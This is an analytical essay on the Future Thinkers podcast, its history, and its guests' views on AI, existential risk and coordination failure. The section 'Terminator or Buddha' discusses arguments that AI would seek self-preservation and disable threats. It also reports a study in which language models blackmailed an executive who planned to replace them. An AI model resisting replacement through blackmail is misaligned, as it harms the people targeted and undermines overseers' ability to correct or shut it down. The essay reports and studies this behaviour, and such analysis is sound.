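# Mike Gilliland and the Future Thinkers podcast on AI, exponential technology and Game B

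## Mike Gilliland and the Future Thinkers podcast

Mike Gilliland is a Canadian multimedia producer who co-hosts Future Thinkers, a podcast about technology, society and consciousness, with Euvie Ivanova. They started it in December 2013 and had reached episode 137 when the audio feed stopped updating in May 2021. Their guests included Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the Ethereum blockchain, the economist Robin Hanson and the psychologist Jordan Peterson. Daniel Schmachtenberger, who talks mainly about risks to civilisation, accounts for seven numbered episodes, more than any other guest. Artificial intelligence was a subject of the first episode, and by the last one the hosts were selling digital tokens to pay for a village in British Columbia. The link between the two is an argument, made mostly by guests, that dangerous technology is fundamentally a failure of coordination, because people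 and states cannot agree to hold back and increasingly cannot agree on what is true.

Gilliland studied audio and video production at the Art Institute of Vancouver, then spent nearly twenty years in multimedia and started several companies, according to *What is Future Thinkers?* by Ivanova and Gilliland. Ivanova studied psychology and worked in media and online marketing. In *Mike Gilliland*, his short biography on the podcast's website, Gilliland calls himself a futurist, an entrepreneur and a "psychonaut", meaning someone who explores altered states of mind. His other projects were the production agency Giant Supernova, a meditation blog and app called Cutting Machinery, and Plovdiv.Digital, which he co-founded. He also says he strongly supports basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. From 2012 to 2020, he and Ivanova were digital nomads, working online as they moved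 from country to country.

None of this is technical work on AI. Gilliland mostly asks the questions on the podcast, and we can learn little about his views from a guest's answers. He gives his own opinions in the episodes without a guest, but he shares those conversations with Ivanova, so it is often fairer to credit a view to both of them.

### Format and audience

For the first six episodes, Gilliland and Ivanova talked to each other. The first guest in the episode index on the Future Thinkers site is Jesse Lawler, who discussed transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind, in episode 7 (FTP007). Many later episodes had guests, but the hosts also kept recording conversations with each other. The dated feed from Future Thinkers (2021) lists sixteen episodes between 9 November and 14 December 2018, fourteen of them without a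 guest. The podcast released long interviews in parts. All three parts of one Schmachtenberger interview appeared on 18 July 2018, and an interview with the philosopher Ken Wilber ran in five parts over December 2019 and January 2020.

The hosts paid for the show with sponsorship, listeners' donations and, from 2019, courses. The sponsors they thanked in 2017 were blockchain companies. The hosts also promoted Qualia, a supplement from Neurohacker Collective. When Jordan Greenhall first came on in December 2017 to talk about global collapse, they introduced Greenhall as being from that company and linked to the product in the notes. The show therefore had a business tie to the company of a guest who did much to set its later direction, though this has no bearing on whether Greenhall was right.

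By June 2019 Gilliland and Ivanova were selling two courses, Cultivating Sovereignty and Integrating the Shadow. They opened a members' area that November and began live question sessions with past guests in December. From March 2020, Future Thinkers often released only part of an interview for free and kept the full version for members, who paid at least five dollars a month. The public recordings from the podcast's last year therefore omit some of what its guests said.

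Neither the hosts nor the podcast directories give an audience figure, so it is hard to establish how many people listened. The hosts say that Forbes and the BBC featured Future Thinkers among the best podcasts and that it reached the top 40 of the iTunes technology category. *What people are saying*, the podcast's press page, identifies the features as a BBC Future list of podcasts to make you smarter and a Forbes list of must-listen technology shows. Gilliland and Ivanova also list the World Economic Forum in their Apple Podcasts description, *Future Thinkers*, but it has no entry among the selected features on the press page.

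Outside listings confirm little beyond the show's existence and dates. Apple files it under technology. Podstatus, a service that tracks podcast rankings, lists *Future Thinkers* by Gilliland and Ivanova (2021) with 100 episodes, the last from 27 May 2021. That count is probably a cap on what the service reads, because the latest 100 entries in the feed go back only to FTP039, in May 2017.

The hosts' invitations are better evidence of their standing. They sat on panels at the Oslo Freedom Forum in May 2018 and at a blockchain conference in Chicago that August, and Singularity University's podcast interviewed them about humanity's relationship with technology. Several of the other invitations on the press page came from people who had also been on Future Thinkers, or whose shows it had rebroadcast: the systems thinker Jim Rutt, the video channel Rebel Wisdom, the author Tyson Yunkaporta and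 the discussion series The Stoa. The show seems to have been well connected within one circle of podcasts whose hosts interviewed each other. In June 2021, family, friends and listeners also put up enough money for Gilliland and Ivanova to buy 400 acres of land.

### From life extension to villages

Gilliland and Ivanova said they made the first episode, FTP001, for "all of you futurology geeks out there". They warned that theirs was not a hard science podcast and promised to talk about spirituality, entrepreneurship, future societies, AI and the singularity, a hypothetical point at which technological change moves beyond human prediction or control. The first episode covered radical life extension and how a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every field, might treat people. The second episode, on creativity and the singularity, is dated 12 February 2014 in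 an older part of the podcast's feed (Future Thinkers, 2017).

Over the next three years the podcast covered a range of futurist subjects, including the Fermi paradox (why nobody has seen an alien civilisation if such civilisations are likely), virtual reality and the idea that the world is a simulation, psychedelics, Zoltan Istvan's run for US president as a transhumanist, and Hanson's picture of a society of uploaded brains. The most persistent subject was blockchain, a shared record that many computers keep without a central authority. The hosts covered Bitcoin in FTP011, interviewed Buterin in FTP016, and in FTP029 discussed the collapse of The DAO, a code-run investment fund that lost a large sum to an attacker in 2016. As late as June 2017 they gave a whole episode, FTP041, to what blockchains might disrupt.

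The later argument needed two further ideas, and both appeared early. FTP014 is titled *The Exponential Revolution*. The podcast uses "exponential technology" to mean technology whose power to affect the world grows by repeated multiplication. Something that doubles every year is 1,024 times its original size after ten years, while something that adds its original size every year is eleven times as big. The usual examples are AI, biotechnology and nanotechnology, and P2P Foundation's *Daniel Schmachtenberger on Designing Post-Capitalist Systems To Manage Existential Risk* gives the same three. It summarizes an argument covered two sections below. The hosts had already seen one consequence by FTP025, an interview with the transhumanist James Hughes. They wrote that as such tools get cheaper, a single individual can increasingly have a major impact on the world.

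The other idea is existential risk, a risk that could end the human species or permanently destroy its prospects. The hosts defined it similarly in the notes to FTP023, in which Phil Torres went through the biggest candidates. Even a war that killed hundreds of millions would fall outside the definition if the survivors could rebuild, because the damage to humanity's prospects would not be permanent.

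The podcast had touched on extinction before FTP046, the Schmachtenberger interview of 16 October 2017. Torres had already appeared, as had Schmachtenberger himself, in FTP036, on a "global phase shift". In late 2017 risk gradually began to become the podcast's main subject. Greenhall discussed collapse and the need for collective intelligence in December, then sovereignty in January 2018, which on the podcast means a person's ability to perceive, judge and act for themselves. The first half of 2018 still included episodes on cryptocurrency, basic income and Liberland, a would-be state founded by the Czech politician Vít Jedlička. The new subject became dominant only from that summer, with the three-part Schmachtenberger interview and Greenhall's return in September.

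The podcast then turned to psychology. Greenhall divided sovereignty into three capacities, perception, sensemaking and agency. If a civilisation is in danger from nuclear weapons and runaway AI because its members are poor at all three, training individuals looks like a remedy. Gilliland and Ivanova spent the end of 2018 on an eight-part series about Jungian archetypes, the recurring figures such as the Warrior or the Mother that the psychiatrist Carl Jung took to be patterns in every human mind. In the spring of 2019 they discussed how to loosen one's attachment to group identities, and then the "shadow", Jung's term for the parts of oneself that one refuses to see. That June they interviewed John Vervaeke, a cognitive scientist at the University of Toronto, about the "meaning crisis", his name for a widespread loss of the sense that life has meaning or purpose.

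The turn to self-development also had a commercial side. The hosts said that their June 2019 episode on sovereignty, FTP097, drew its ideas from the weekly group calls of a course they were running at the time. The podcast and the courses now supported each other, and the argument alone is unlikely to explain the turn. But it would be unfair to attribute it to sales, because the show had covered meditation and Buddhism since FTP001, years before the hosts had anything to sell.

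In August 2019 Gilliland and Ivanova talked about founding a retreat centre, and on 10 September they released an interview with Rutt about Game B, a proposed cooperative successor to today's competitive social order. The two ideas soon merged. After two episodes on the coronavirus pandemic in spring 2020, the podcast began a series that June on "regenerative" villages, settlements that restore the land and community around them. The series opened with James Ehrlich, whose company designs such villages, and later featured the farmer Richard Perkins and the designer Daniel Christian Wahl. Rutt returned in December 2020 to talk about putting Game B into practice. In February 2021 Miriam Martineau, who had lived for ten years in an intentional community in rural British Columbia, explained how to run one.

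The podcast still covered AI in the meantime. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, discussed artificial intelligence and artificial consciousness over two episodes in January 2019, and the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff criticised transhumanism that April. But FTP001 is the only episode in the index with "artificial intelligence" in its title.

The hosts' descriptions of their own show changed in the same way. They now say they talk about the evolution of technology, society and consciousness "towards a Game B society". In *What We're Up To*, Gilliland and Ivanova group their subjects under sensemaking and sovereignty, resilience and shadow work, the upgrading of culture and society, and the meaning crisis. AI, the singularity and life extension are no longer on the list. Their selection of top episodes starts with Schmachtenberger's three-part interview and Greenhall on collapse,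 and includes nothing from before Peterson's appearance in FTP038. Future Thinkers' *SMART VILLAGE* adds a school and a platform for building villages to the podcast and the online community. An outside directory entry, Second Renaissance's *Future Thinkers*, gives the topics as ecology and community, although the project began with the hosts wondering whether a machine would turn out like the Terminator or the Buddha.

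Some readers would call all this "metamodern", a loose label for an outlook that comes after postmodernism. People who hold it share the postmodern suspicion of grand stories about progress, but try to believe in something and build it anyway. The hosts use the word lightly, for colour, and organise under the name Game B. They asked Wilber about the metamodernism movement in December 2019, and in Future Thinkers' *Our Story*, a later post about the village, they call one of their projects both "a metamodern dojo" and "a bootloader for Game B". Second Renaissance does not apply the word to them.

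### After the feed stopped

FTP137, the last numbered episode, came out on 28 April 2021 and presented the land that the hosts hoped to buy. One more entry, on 27 May, announced the sale of their first NFT, a verifiably unique crypto token, with the proceeds going to the village. The feed appears to end there, and Podstatus gives the same final date. That was eighteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so nearly everything Gilliland and his guests said about AI on the podcast concerns either systems that did not yet exist or systems much weaker than ChatGPT.

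Since then he and Ivanova have published mainly about the village. In August 2021 Future Thinkers (2021) announced on a blog that the project had officially started. *Our Story* dates from about the middle of 2022, since the hosts write in it that a year had passed since the first token sale. It also introduces PortalDAO, an organisation whose members were to help run the experimental side of the village through tokens. Later posts on the Future Thinkers site include a video on the hard lessons of the first year, followed by an offer of work in exchange for a stay in the 2023 season. On the current page for the land, near the town of Clearwater, Future Thinkers take bookings for camping, list retreats as still to be announced and ask for private investors and lenders.

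Gilliland seems to have made no public statement of his own about AI in these years. The closest is an invitation to an evening talk, Future Thinkers' *Smart Villages and the Post-AI World*, which gives no date and names neither host. The invitation probably dates from late 2025, because its event number comes after that of a November meetup of EthVancouver (2025), a local group of Ethereum enthusiasts.

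## What Gilliland and his guests said about AI

### Terminator or Buddha

The podcast opened with an argument for not fearing AI. In the notes to FTP001, Gilliland and Ivanova wrote that an AI would not share the vulnerabilities, fears or desires of "us mere mortals", and asked whether a superintelligence would behave more like Terminator or Buddha. They posted no transcript, so the only written record is the notes and the listeners' comments below them. Future Thinkers' later short video *What if Artificial Intelligence was enlightened?* gives the argument in full. Its transcript does not name the narrator, so it is safest to credit both hosts. The video came out before 27 June 2016, when Future Thinkers (2016) released the second in the series.

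The argument goes roughly like this:

1. People are violent, fearful and attached to things because evolution gave them bodies and egos that work that way.
2. An AI will have no body and none of these old instincts. It will be "the top levels of our brain, minus the lizard brain".
3. It will have backups everywhere, so it will not fear death as people do.
4. A conscious mind without a body, fear or attachment is what meditators mean by enlightenment.
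5. So a superintelligence might be more like Buddha than Terminator.

The first premise is plausible enough. The main problem is the fourth, which assumes that an AI would be conscious and that removing bad motives leaves compassion, though a thermostat has no ego and isn't compassionate. The narrator partly concedes this at the end of the video, saying that an AI becomes the next Buddha only if people teach it mental control, meditation and a "world-centric" viewpoint. If people have to teach it those values, then losing the body is not enough, and the outcome depends on whether anyone knows how to teach them.

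A listener called Frank replied under FTP001 with a better argument than the hosts'. He took them to mean that AI would be harmless because it has no body or human emotions, and that its goal might be to gain knowledge. If that were its only goal, it would have a reason to keep running for as long as possible, because it cannot learn once it stops. If it judged people to be a potential danger to it, it would have a reason to disable them first. None of this requires consciousness, which Frank thought unnecessary for intelligence, or a fear of death. Backups change little, because although they reduce the loss when one machine goes down, people could still delete every copy or change the system's goal.

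The last step is the weakest. A system with the goal of staying on has a reason to deal with threats, but attacking people is only one way to do that, and a bad one if the system needs them to supply its electricity. A weak system would do better to cooperate. Frank's conclusion holds best for a system strong enough to win, which is the kind the hosts were asking about.

Versions of Frank's argument were already in print. Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that advanced AI systems with almost any goal would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and resist changes to their goals. Nick Bostrom developed the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and added that a mind of almost any level of intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal. If he is right, an AI's intelligence is no reason to expect it to be wise or kind like a Buddha.

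Nobody could test any of this in 2013, but by 2025 researchers could, at least crudely. *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), an Anthropic study by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, put sixteen language models from several developers in simulated companies. In one scenario, company emails available to the model showed that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs of one version. The researchers had deliberately closed off most of the harmless options, and they knew of no such case in real use. Still, the result counts against the idea that software without a body has nothing to defend.

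It does not quite vindicate Frank, though, because some models resorted to blackmail even when the researchers told them that the replacement would pursue the same goal. A pure knowledge-seeker should be willing to hand over to a better one, unless it distrusts what it was told. Another listener, Lerato Msimanga, may have come closer to the explanation when she commented that AI would intensify human strengths and deficiencies, because people would be creating it "within the confines of our own evolution". Language models learn from human writing, and characters in human writing usually try not to die. The models may have picked up self-preservation from us without having a lizard brain. If so, the second premise fails for the kind of AI that people actually built.

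Gilliland and Ivanova's view of AI varied across the early episodes. In FTP002 they discussed whether people would merge with AI and what part nanotechnology might play. The notes from Future Thinkers include the idea that the limits of human experience can be good for creativity, which is hard to reconcile with FTP001, where a machine seemed better off without those limits. The notes also list *Friendship is Optimal*, a My Little Pony fan fiction about an AI built to satisfy people's values through friendship and ponies. The AI uploads humanity into a pony world and turns the rest of the planet into computing hardware. It bears no one ill will, and is a fair illustration of Frank's point. FTP004 was about the film *Her*, in which a man falls in love with his operating system, and Gilliland and Ivanova used it to discuss relationships between humans and AI.

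### Dangerous tools and the people who might use them

Gilliland and Ivanova heard a much darker view in early 2016, when they interviewed Émile Torres for *Existential Risks to Humanity* (FTP023). Torres, then publishing as Phil Torres, had just written a book on religion, science and the end of the world. Torres mainly argued that the power to destroy on a large scale was spreading from states to individuals. Nuclear weapons are hard to make because uranium and plutonium are rare and dangerous to handle, but microbes reproduce, so someone who has anthrax will not run out of it. Torres thought that a malicious biohacker could set up a basement laboratory for $700, and that someone at home might, at least in theory, hit on the code for a self-improving AI.

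Gilliland had raised the subject himself. He said that he and Ivanova had been talking that day about home chemistry laboratories, and that a lone terrorist with a little knowledge could "easily" make a biological weapon in a garage. He overstated how easy this is, because producing a working weapon takes much more than owning equipment, including skill that Torres's $700 does not buy. Ivanova extended the worry to AI, adding that a programmer could create one that goes rogue.

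The basement scenario looks wrong for AI so far, because the companies that train the strongest models spend billions on data centres. But when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. That is closer to Torres's microbes, because copies cost far less than the original.

Torres complained that people who studied these risks looked almost entirely at the tools and ignored the "agents", meaning whoever might want to use them. A pathogen in a freezer, for example, does nothing until somebody takes it out. Torres was most worried about apocalyptic religious groups, who may believe that the world must end to be saved. Torres expected apocalyptic feeling to rise around 2076, which roughly corresponds to 1500 in the Islamic calendar, as it had around the year 1400, which fell in 1979, when militants seized the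 Grand Mosque in Mecca. The forecast is weakly supported, because Torres gave examples from only one such turn of the century. But the general point is sound and applies to AI too, because how dangerous a capable system is depends partly on who has it and what they want.

Torres offered three large remedies: colonising space, building a superintelligence, and using technology to make people more rational and moral. A friendly superintelligence might help with climate change and guide humanity through what Torres called an "obstacle course of risk", but superintelligence was also perhaps the greatest risk to humanity's long-term survival. Torres distinguished a quantitative superintelligence, which thinks as we do but faster and with more memory, from a qualitative one, which has concepts that we cannot have, just as a dog cannot have the concept of a boson (a type of subatomic particle).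 A qualitative superintelligence might protect us from cosmic dangers that we could never understand.

Nobody in the interview pointed out that if people cannot understand the danger, they also cannot check the machine's warning about it. They would have to trust the machine, and a deceptive machine could give the same warning. The more a qualitative superintelligence could do for us, the more we would need to be sure of its motives beforehand. Torres did say that making one friendly would be very difficult.

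Gilliland thought people were looking for clever solutions to global threats and neglecting the individual. He found space colonisation frightening because it meant leaving Eden for a desert planet, and he warned of trouble "if we can't collectively move up in consciousness before we move up technologically". He asked Torres about meditation and psychedelics as ways to increase empathy, and later said that a severe lack of empathy was central to many of the planet's problems. Torres admitted to having no good reason for leaving empathy out of the book, and mentioned research on a pill that seemed to make people more empathetic.

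This is the clearest statement of Gilliland's own position in the interview, and it anticipates a lot of what the podcast did later. But it is a weak answer to the threat he and Torres had just described. If a billion people have access to a dangerous tool and one in a million would use it, that is a thousand people. If meditation halves that number, five hundred remain, and one may be enough. Raising average empathy does little unless it also changes the people at the extreme, who are presumably the least likely to take up meditation. Empathy could help less directly, by making voters and governments more willing to cooperate on controls, but Gilliland did not make that argument here. Ivanova raised a related problem with Torres's plan to enhance human minds, which is that unenhanced people already alive will be around for another eighty or ninety years.

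The interview did not make the hosts pessimistic. In September 2016, Future Thinkers posted a short manifesto in which an unnamed narrator listed a "hostile artificial intelligence takeover" among the futures they did not have in mind.

Torres's views changed more. Torres had introduced the podcast's audience to existential risk, but later became a prominent critic of longtermism, a philosophy that many people in that field hold. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a moral priority, usually because so many people could live in it. In the essay *Against Longtermism* (2021), Torres argued that this view can make present suffering look trivial beside trillions of possible future lives, and could justify terrible acts in their name. Torres also warned of the dangers of radical longtermism in the interview *Émile Torres on Transhumanism, Longtermism and Existential Risks*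 (Danaylov, 2023). The interviewer, Nikola Danaylov, had been a guest on Future Thinkers in FTP010.

### Uploads, optimism and a defence of humans

In his interview for Future Thinkers' *The Age of Em* (FTP030, 5 July 2016), Robin Hanson described digital minds very different from the hosts' Buddha. These "ems" are human brains scanned cell by cell and run as software. They would want friends, lovers and respect, and would gossip about their colleagues, because a copy of a human mind keeps human psychology. Ems are a counterexample to FTP001 because they inherit their egos from the humans they were copied from, even if they have no biological bodies.

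Hanson does support the hosts on one point, since he expected ems to be fairly relaxed about what we would call dying. An em might make many copies of itself at the start of a working day and erase most of them at the end, which would be two or three times as productive as letting each one rest. He thought ems would get used to this, and Gilliland supposed it would stop being a big deal once it was common.

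Hanson estimated that the em economy would double about every month and that a typical em would run at a thousand times human speed, so a month would feel like about 83 years, or roughly one career. But factories could make ems even faster than the economy grew, so wages would fall until they barely covered the cost of existing. Even if most people refused to live like that, a few dozen willing people could fill the whole economy with copies of themselves.

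Gilliland asked whether a socialist em economy was impossible. Hanson replied that supply and demand was only a first approximation, and that regulation might conceivably raise wages tenfold, but only if it was global and quite intrusive. Such regulation would require everyone to agree to hold back and someone to catch the cheats, a problem that later dominated the podcast.

Hanson described a route to AI through brain scans, and thought the necessary computers, scans and cell models might all be ready within about a century. Developers have since built very capable systems without scanning anyone. His argument about wages does not really depend on brains, though, since it assumes only a worker that can do what people do and is cheap to copy. Hanson has moved on from ems to AI in general. Info-Tech's *Our Guest Robin Hanson Discusses* reports his view that we should think of AI as our descendants,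 and that the greater danger is humanity losing its ability to evolve culturally.

Kevin Kelly was much more cheerful. Future Thinkers (2019) released the second half of his interview on 23 January 2019. According to the podcast's notes, Kelly said that AIs "will make us better humans" and talked about people working alongside many varieties of conscious AI, in new jobs such as "AI whisperer". That job was a decent guess at prompt engineering, the work of finding instructions that get good results from a language model. Another claim in the notes, that asking good questions is a human trait AIs cannot replicate, has held up less well. Language models now routinely propose research questions, some of them good.

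Kelly also thought that studying history can make us optimistic. History can support optimism about poverty or disease, but it is weaker evidence about extinction, because only a species that has survived so far, even if by luck, can study its history. The AI safety movement also came up in connection with the inconsistency of human ethics. That inconsistency is a problem for anyone who hopes to teach a machine good values, including the makers of the enlightenment video.

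Douglas Rushkoff, whose first episode Future Thinkers (2019) released on 3 April, objected to this whole approach. According to the Future Thinkers notes, he discussed the danger of surrendering human nature to abstractions such as the economy or technology, and whether amplifying one human ability necessarily decreases another. If it does, Torres's plan to engineer more rational people would weaken some other ability, a drawback Torres did not consider. Rushkoff's complaint about digital technology was that "we took this yuppie, utilitarian, capitalist thing and digitized that". He attributed dystopian visions of the future to a lack of imagination, similar to what the hosts had said about Terminator. But he wanted to defend human nature against machines, while the hosts had looked to machines for something better.

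### The guests who never came

None of these people built advanced AI or did technical work on making it safe, and it seems no other guest did either. Future Thinkers' episode index lists nobody as a developer of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work a person can do) or as a technical AI safety researcher. The closest is Cris Beasley, a former AI startup founder, who came on to talk about negative emotions. The index omits five episodes, but Future Thinkers identify three as interviews with Vinay Gupta about enlightenment, and the other two were probably Gupta's first appearance, on topics including Ethereum and space colonisation.

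*Artificial Intelligence*, Gilliland and Ivanova's archive of episodes on the subject, lists nothing newer than Kelly's interview, although the podcast ran for more than two years after that. Gilliland therefore never had to defend the "no ego" argument on his show against someone who trains or tests AI systems, and the standard objection came from a listener. There is no sign that he has publicly returned to the argument since.

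## Exponential technology, coordination failure and sensemaking

Daniel Schmachtenberger gave Gilliland and Ivanova a way of thinking about AI that did not depend on the machine's goals. In October 2017, when Future Thinkers interviewed him for FTP046, Gilliland asked him what the biggest existential risks were. Schmachtenberger listed solar storms, asteroids, ecological collapse, a third world war, nanotechnology and AI, and then said that deeper causes lay behind them. By the three-part interview of July 2018, FTP057 to 059, he was calling these causes "generator functions". He thought that tackling ocean dead zones, plastic or species extinction separately would delay collapse by a year at most, because so many other routes to it would remain.

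### Rivalry on a finite planet

The first generator function is rivalry combined with exponential technology. The 2018 transcript from Future Thinkers is long and full of digressions, but the core of it comes down to five steps:

1. In a rivalrous game, one side wins at another's expense. Rivals harm each other on purpose, and they also harm what they share by polluting it, using it up or spreading lies.
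2. Technology increases the harm they can do. Nobody keeps an advantage for long after using it, because the others copy it.
3. Exponential technology multiplies this power again and again, and nobody can get the world to stop developing it.
4. The planet can take only so much harm.
5. So if people keep competing like this, they will eventually destroy everyone, including the winners.

Schmachtenberger uses the history of war to explain why he thinks nobody can opt out. In his account, once one tribe found that it could kill its neighbours and take their river front, every other tribe had to arm or lose by default. Small tribes banded together against bigger ones, and the same pressure later produced kingdoms, nation states and trading blocs. Other predators never became as powerful as humans. Lions improve only about as quickly as gazelles do, and great white sharks have nothing like the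 mile-long drift nets that people fish with.

Schmachtenberger, though, tends to conflate having the power to do harm with doing it. He said in FTP046 that the superpowers had hundreds of times the nuclear capacity needed to kill all life on Earth and kept building more. The world's stockpile had actually fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 15,000 when he spoke, and even the larger number probably could not have killed all life. Still, Lili Xia and colleagues (2022) modelled the famine that would follow a nuclear war between the United States and Russia, and estimated that more than five billion people could die. He was right that nobody could win such a war, but wrong that rivals can only escalate, since the stockpile had shrunk.

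A more modest version of the argument still holds. Suppose rivalry carries a 1% chance of global catastrophe each year. The chance of at least one catastrophe over a century is then about 63%, and it approaches certainty over longer periods if the yearly risk never falls. But rivals who keep reducing the yearly risk fast enough could survive indefinitely. Whether they can depends on treaties, inspections and safety engineering.

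The second generator function is the way people make things. A forest recycles its dead matter and regrows after a fire, whereas an industrial economy digs materials up in one place and dumps them as waste in another. Schmachtenberger calls the forest complex, because it organises and repairs itself, and the economy merely complicated. He thinks the economy is consuming the natural world it depends on, and that people should turn all waste back into raw material. Nature recycles less completely than he suggests, since coal is largely the remains of ancient plants that never fully rotted, but his point about waste piling up is fair.

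Schmachtenberger compared capitalism to a paperclip maximiser, the AI in a thought experiment that Bostrom made famous. A company tells the AI to make as many paperclips as possible, and it turns everything into paperclips, including people. Schmachtenberger had just read an article that made the comparison, and he explained it with a tree. A living tree shelters birds, holds the soil and produces oxygen, but whoever cuts it down gets $10,000 worth of timber. Money reduces all that value to one number, and people with money can use it to get more. The economy therefore keeps turning living things into capital, even if nobody wants this. Ivanova said it sounded like "grey goo", the scenario in which tiny self-copying machines consume the world, and he agreed.

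His best example, from 2018, was Facebook. Because the company made money from advertising, it used AI to find whatever kept each person on the site longest. If envy or polarising news worked best, the site showed people more of it, though nobody at Facebook had set out to make them miserable.

The comparison shows well how a simple target can go wrong, but it works poorly for control. Bostrom's machine would be clever enough to stop anyone from changing its goal, whereas governments can tax carbon, ban ivory and protect forests. They sometimes do, though often late and against heavy lobbying. An economy also contains millions of people who want different things, while the machine's only goal is to make paperclips.

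### The forest and the drones

In a multipolar trap, each party does what is best for itself, and everyone ends up worse off. Schmachtenberger's example is a forest that several tribes share. They would all like to keep it, but each expects another tribe to cut down any trees it spares and perhaps use the wood against it in a war. So each tribe cuts as fast as it can, and the forest disappears. He thinks countries are in the same trap with AI weapons. Nobody, however rich, would be safe in a world of armed drones that recognise faces, yet countries develop them because each expects the others to. He said a treaty would not help, because both sides would sign it, cheat in secret and spy on each other.

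In a simple example, two countries, A and B, each decide whether to build a weapon. The numbers are invented and measure how well each country does.

| | B refrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A builds** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B refrains, A gets 4 by building and 3 by refraining. If B builds, A gets 1 by building and 0 by refraining. A gets more by building whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both build and get 1 each when they could have had 3 each if both had refrained.

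If a treaty imposes a penalty of 2 for building and the chance of detection is *p*, building is worth 4 − 2*p* when the other country refrains and 1 − 2*p* when it builds. Refraining is still worth 3 and 0, so it is better in both cases once *p* exceeds one half. A harsher penalty lowers this threshold, to one in ten for a penalty of 10.

Schmachtenberger's pessimism about treaties therefore depends on *p* being low, or on nobody punishing cheats. Sometimes he is right. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no inspections, and secretly ran a huge weapons programme. But the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let the United States and the Soviet Union inspect each other's sites, and they destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. That treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew, accusing Russia of cheating.

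Shared land also has a better record than the forest story suggests. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected examples in *Governing the Commons* (1990). In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade people to send more cows to the common pasture than they could feed over the winter. A local official fined offenders and kept half the money, which gave him a reason to catch them. Japanese villages ran patrols in their common lands. Ostrom also described commons that people ruined, but the villagers of Törbel escaped the trap while still competing for grass.

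Schmachtenberger would probably reply that villagers can monitor each other because they can see each other's cows. In FTP046 he said that nuclear deterrence was possible because only large states could build the bombs, and they could watch one another. By 2018 he was warning that small groups would get catastrophic technology that nobody could monitor, which is close to Torres's worry about basement laboratories. This objection is serious because the chance of catching any one builder falls when there are thousands of possible builders, and a penalty does little to deter someone who expects to die. But it is an even bigger problem for his own solution, a cooperative civilisation, which would have to win over everybody if one person could cause a catastrophe. Inspectors could at least watch the suppliers of the DNA or computer chips that a small group would need.

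Schmachtenberger also says that nobody can win these contests, which is hard to reconcile with the trap, because the trap requires winning to look worthwhile. Suppose that building alone brings 2 instead of 4. A country that trusts the other to refrain should then refrain as well, and get 3. It should build only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to build. Distrust is then the only reason to build, and inspections and reassurance could fix that without any penalty. Schmachtenberger can keep both claims by saying that whoever refrains loses now and everyone loses later, which is roughly what he does say. But then much depends on how far ahead leaders look and whether they believe him.

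### What Schmachtenberger would build instead

Schmachtenberger wants to replace rivalry with "anti-rivalrous" arrangements, in which one person's gain also benefits others. His first example is the shopping trolley. A shop that serves 10,000 people a month needs only about 220 trolleys because customers return them, and nobody minds that someone else is using one. Private cars sit idle about 95% of the time, so a shared fleet of self-driving cars could move everyone with far less metal. If someone rides to a workshop and makes something that others can use, they benefit from that ride too.

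Schmachtenberger would also change how groups make decisions. At present, for example, someone proposes a bridge, someone else objects that it will kill owls, and a vote leaves half the group angry. He would first find out what everyone cares about and then look for a design that suits them all, perhaps with the bridge further along the river. This is good advice when such a design exists, but he did not explain what to do otherwise.

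Between the two interviews he changed his mind about incentives. In FTP046 he wanted an economy that aligned everyone's incentives with everyone else's wellbeing. In 2018 he said he had got this wrong. He argued that someone who rewards you for doing what they want is overriding your judgment, and he thought a good society would eventually have no structural incentives. People would have free access to what they need and would create things for enjoyment and recognition. A drawback is that such a society couldn't use fines, which worked in Törbel.

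Ivanova asked how a civilisation that isn't built to win wars would survive one that is. Schmachtenberger answered that it would need the strength not to lose, without trying to dominate anyone. Its people would have the advantage of cooperating so well that they out-invented everyone else. Outsiders could copy its weapons and turn them against it, but if they copied its way of cooperating, they would become part of the new civilisation.

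This is hard to believe, because an army can copy the teamwork without the goodwill. Schmachtenberger himself says that tribes learnt to work together so that they could beat other tribes. When Gilliland asked Jordan Greenhall in FTP047 for examples of groups that already think well together, one of Greenhall's examples was a SEAL team.

Gilliland did not press Schmachtenberger on any of this, and called the plan exciting. Apart from a question about tokens in 2017, he mostly asked which way the world was heading, how to explain such ideas to people whose daily experience contradicts them, and what to read. Ivanova asked more of the awkward questions, including whether human nature would be an obstacle and whether anyone was building a prototype. Schmachtenberger answered the prototype question with "Kind of but not really," because the existing communities still had to buy their computers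 from Apple.

### When rivals gain by lying

In FTP046 Schmachtenberger said that one way to describe the "real existential risk" was a loss of sensemaking, the ability to work out what is true and what matters. If people cannot rank the dangers they face, they will waste effort on the wrong ones. He said estimates of how long coral reefs had left varied so much that the problem was either the most important in the world or one that could wait, and he was just as unsure about the risks from advanced AI.

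He blamed competition for this too. A company gains by hiding what it knows, a prospector by telling everyone that the gold is somewhere else, and a footballer by feinting to the left. Exponential technology provides more channels for deception, and he feared that people could become too confused to recover.

Better information would not save the forest, because the tribes already know what is happening to the trees and cut them down anyway. Sensemaking can help people escape the trap if they are wrong about the payoffs or each other's intentions, but not if they are right about both. Confusion would still make treaties harder, since people have to agree about what the inspectors found before they can impose a penalty.

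Inspectors would also have to overcome secrecy that seems justified. A company may withhold details to keep rivals from copying dangerous work, but one that only wants to stay ahead would give the same reason.

Schmachtenberger said that about 50% of articles in medical journals such as JAMA turn out within five years to be wrong, misinterpreted or badly done, so a reader might as well consult tea leaves. Gilliland replied "That's unbelievable", but neither host asked where the figure came from.

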